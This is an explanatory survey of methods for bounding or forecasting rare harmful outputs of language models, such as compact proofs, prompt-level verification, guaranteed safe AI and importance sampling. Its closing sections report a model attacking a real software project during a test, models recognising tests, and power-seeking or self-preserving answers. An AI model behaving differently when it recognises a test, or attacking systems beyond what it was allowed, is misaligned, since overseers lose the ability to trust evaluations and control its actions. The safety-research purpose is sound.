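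An agent adds another loop, in which a conventional program passes the model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to the model. The code that runs the network may still be small and generic, but the program that calls the tools can do anything they allow.

The argument assumes a reference function and few inputs, and large language models have neither. Developers describe the behaviour they want in prose, for example that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that making this precise would take a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation.

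A probabilistic target still makes sense for large language models, but it has to be strict because they are used so heavily. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query means about one failure a day.

### Proofs about very small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how accurate some small transformers are over all their possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy to compare with the results of shorter proofs.

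To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the network does its task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each token contributes to the output. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies it.

Because of this structure, one check can cover many inputs. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 40, 11. If the network is right on every sequence that ends in 11 and uses only 40, 11 and either 5 or 20, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It can be made even shorter by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

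| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use approximations, with a method that tightens the bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use approximations without that method | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the network made it possible to cut the work of the proof by a factor of about four million, while the accuracy that could be proven fell by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by a further factor of sixteen lowered the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The networks were just as accurate throughout, so these drops reflect performance that the proofs did not account for.

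The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. If each layer can double any error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the worst-case error after 12 layers is about 41, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. Zakrzewski's Lipschitz constant is pessimistic in the same way, but here the pessimism is repeated at every layer.

People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's internal activity at many layers as a combination of simpler features. Its main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The method gave meaningful limits for individual parts of a layer, but the limit for the whole model was too loose to be informative.

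Other recent work proves narrower statements or lays theoretical groundwork. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove facts about where a transformer directs its attention when the input changes within a small region. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) relate transformers to weighted automata, a simpler kind of machine for which verification methods already exist.

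### Proofs about one prompt

Verification is more practical for a single prompt, because the only unknown is which answer the model will generate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Its program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished answer and sends each finished one to an automatic checker.

Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail have 0.12, and unfinished answers make up the other 0.18. The chance of an acceptable answer is then between 0.70 and 0.88. These bounds hold even if the search stops early.

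Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a bad answer was above 10 per cent, and safe otherwise. Of 300 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, the program proved 279 risky and one safe for Llama-3.3-70B, and 54 risky and 142 safe for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

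A "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic answer one time in ten, where "toxic" means flagged by a trained classifier. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation required grows quickly with length. To prove a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, the program would have to resolve all but a billionth of the total probability.

Proving that a prompt is dangerous is easier than proving it safe, because it only requires finding enough harmful answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer the search towards harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, however the search was steered, but it can never show that a prompt is safe.

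### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking what an AI system does instead of how its network works. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

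Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu has the same form, with a model of how the aircraft move, a rule against near-collisions and a search that acts as the verifier. If the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it, the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a formal model, not the physical world. He argued that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are far too complex to model accurately enough.

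Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three answers. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing for every way a person might act. Second, an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous only if its world is predictable enough to model. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

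The last answer is correct, but an assumption can be stated and still be inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. The answer about dangerous plans is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen.

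By 2026 the approach worked best on software, where a specification can be exact and needs little knowledge of the outside world. The machine-checked proof about the xv6 kernel is an example. Software can also limit an agent directly. If a payment program blocks every transfer above $100, engineers can prove that the limit holds whatever the language model outputs.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss shields, which are components that block or repair unsafe actions, and note that a shield's guarantee depends on what the system perceives. In one of their examples, a car's network learns to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. The mistake does no harm until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may drive through red lights. Marra and colleagues list establishing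 when guarantees about the parts extend to the whole system as a problem that is still open.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Statistics may show how rare an output is when nobody can prove that a model avoids it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The study chose tokens that a model would predict for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would usually not produce such a token in so few runs.

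To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Even that gives only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens, so the reference values for those are rough. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling favours inputs that make the target token more likely. One version adjusts each input token separately, and another changes the input step by step.
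- Activation extrapolation never needs to see the target token. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would combine to produce the token.

Importance sampling was more accurate than the better form of extrapolation. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a normal curve to the token's score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. This result is a reason for caution about methods such as RoMA, which also relies on a normal curve. Levy and Perl themselves give language models as an example where the assumption of a normal curve can fail.

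Extrapolation could still help where searching is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

These experiments concerned single tokens and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, while real harm usually requires a long answer or a series of actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends importance sampling to whole answers. The method samples from a copy of the model whose internal activity has been changed to make harmful answers more common.

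### Forecasting from a small test

A developer also needs to know what will happen when people send far more queries than any test contains. A query that fails to elicit a harmful answer once may succeed if someone repeats it often enough, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query elicits one. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

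The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

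Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability that the model gives any useful instructions.

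They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

A low probability of a harmful answer on each query can still add up to a high probability over many queries. If a million independent queries each have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which stops being true when attackers learn from earlier attempts.

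### When a model can recognise a test

Every statistical method described so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. There is little reason to doubt this for a fuel gauge, because its network receives twelve numbers that look the same whether they come from a tank or a simulator. The assumption is less safe for a language model, because the text it reads may contain signs of a test, such as an implausibly neat scenario or an invented company.

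The UK AI Security Institute reported evidence of this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cybersecurity test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When the institute studied the incident, it found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell whether the newer models are safer in general or only when a situation looks like a test.

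A simple calculation shows what this can do to a zero-failure bound. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of tests and never fails on those. On the rest it fails with probability p, as it does in use. Its failure rate in tests is then (1 − r)p, so a test that shows this rate to be below e establishes only that

p < e/(1 − r).

For example, 13.8 million passed tests give a limit of one in a million if the model recognises none of them. If it recognises 99 per cent, the limit is one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no limit, however many it passes. Engineers cannot easily correct for this, because they don't know what share of the tests the model recognises. But if recognising a test does not change what the model does, the original limit still holds.

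This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Developers train models on examples that resemble tests, and the good behaviour may not carry over to situations that look different. A model's own commentary is also an unreliable guide to what it will do. Wadhwa and colleagues studied two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. They proved that the final answer had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing that check in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

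Fixed weights partly solve this problem. A model with fixed weights and settings gives the same probabilities for the same text, so its probabilities can differ between a test and real use only if the text differs. Developers can therefore build tests from records of real use. This is harder for agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next, and the records contain only the results of actions that were actually taken.

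Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs so broad that every situation the model might meet in use has some probability, however small. A method for estimating the probability of rare outputs could then be used to check for catastrophic behaviour anywhere in that range. Importance sampling would still have to find an input that triggers the behaviour. Extrapolation doesn't need one, but it was less accurate than importance sampling even on networks with at most four layers.
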